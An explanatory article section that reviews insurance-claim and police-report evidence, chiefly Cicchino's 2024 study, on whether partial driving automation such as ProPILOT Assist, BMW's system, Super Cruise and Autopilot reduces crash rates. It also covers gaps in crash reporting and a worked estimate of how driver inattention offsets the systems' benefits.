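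### Insurance claims and crash rates

Comparing cars with and without partial automation avoids the need to reconstruct each crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, does this with insurance claims. An early HLDI bulletin reported signs that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, and called for more research into how. HLDI's 2021 analyses did not support this. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them, but adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce claims further. BMW's Level 2 system also had no detectable benefit beyond that of the simpler features.

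HLDI's data come from insurers of 85% of US private passenger vehicles, but as CleanTechnica (2024) notes, they don't show the type of road where a crash happened or whether the system was on. The many claims for low-speed collisions could therefore hide any effect on highways.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, addressed part of this problem by using police reports from 17 states and mileage estimated from odometer readings. She counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, and compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the crash-avoidance features, which act briefly in an emergency. A rate ratio below 1 means that cars equipped with partial automation had fewer crashes per mile.

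| Crash type | Highways with limited access (95% interval) | Other roads with limits of 35 mph or less (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting a vehicle from behind | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Something about the cars or their owners, other than the system, probably explains much of the apparent benefit of about 25% in the Nissan figures for highways. The difference is at least as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, since the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive more carefully, or do more of their driving on highways.

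The results from slow roads do not show that the system is harmful on highways. The two estimates are too imprecise to establish that there were 30% more rear-end crashes than expected, as their ratio (0.74/0.57 = 1.3) might suggest. Cicchino also had only total mileage, with no breakdown by type of road.

These studies could miss a large effect, because drivers use the systems for a small part of their driving. Cicchino cites the Volvo trial, in which different groups used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads. If a system were on for 10% of highway miles and doubled the crash rate during those miles, the overall highway rate would rise by 10%, which is well within the BMW interval. If it halved the crash rate during those miles, the overall rate would fall by 5%.

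A ratio near 1 could also mean that two real effects cancel out, because the crash rate includes both any harm from added inattention and any benefit from the car's steering and braking. To separate them, researchers would need to know when the system was on and what the driver was paying attention to, and these studies recorded neither.

The other studies Cicchino reviews are similarly inconclusive. One compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise on highways and found no meaningful difference in crash risk. Another adjusted Tesla's published crash rates because Autopilot is used heavily on freeways, which are safer than other roads. After the adjustment, the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. The Nissans and BMWs date from 2013 to 2019, and Cicchino warns that their systems don't represent the makers' current ones.

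### What crash reports leave out

Crash reports in the United States often lack the facts needed to show how much these lapses add to the risk. Manufacturers must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but the NTSB found in its BlueCruise investigation that these reports are probably incomplete. Manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes and in how many they report. Ford's remote data collection, for example, does not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. A company that collects more data may therefore appear to have more dangerous cars only because it knows about more of its crashes.

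No federal rule requires cars to record how their partial automation was operating before a crash, so police and investigators may be unable to get that information. An officer at the scene may have little evidence except the driver's account, and a driver who was reading messages has a reason not to admit it.

Redactions are another obstacle. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports on newly identified deaths in federal filings and questions how much the public can learn from the redacted records. The fact that a system was engaged also doesn't establish that the driver was inattentive, or that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how many miles people drove on comparable roads with the system engaged.

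### Convenience or protection?

IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats in a statement from IIHS (2024). Homendy told the NTSB's 2026 meeting that hands-free systems are mainly conveniences, according to WDBO, and contrasted them with automatic emergency braking, which has proven effective. The crash data fit this view. Cicchino found that emergency braking with collision warnings roughly halved the Nissans' rear-end crash rate on highways, but she could not attribute any reduction to partial automation. A carmaker that advertises a safety benefit should have evidence for it, especially when the feature seems to encourage drivers to look away.

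Partial automation may still have a safety benefit that hasn't been demonstrated. A car that keeps its distance and stays in its lane can protect a driver during a lapse she would have had anyway. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. This evidence is indirect, because hard braking isn't a crash and an inattentive driver may fail to brake when she should.

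Another invented example gives an estimate of how much the car must do to offset added inattention. A driver is inattentive for 10% of her manual driving and 34% of her automated driving, and any hazard that arises during a lapse causes a crash unless the car deals with it. If the car offers no help in manual driving, the automation must handle about 71% of these hazards to keep her crash risk from rising. If emergency braking already handles half of them in manual driving, the automation must handle about 85%.

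How often the car can respond without the driver depends heavily on the hazard. When traffic ahead slows gently, a Level 2 system may cope almost every time, so the driver's lapse usually does no harm. If the system can't respond at all to a stopped vehicle at highway speed, the driver has to, and she is 3.4 times as likely to be inattentive as she would be in manual driving. Partial automation could therefore prevent many minor collisions while adding a few at high speed, and a study that counted all crashes equally might find no difference.
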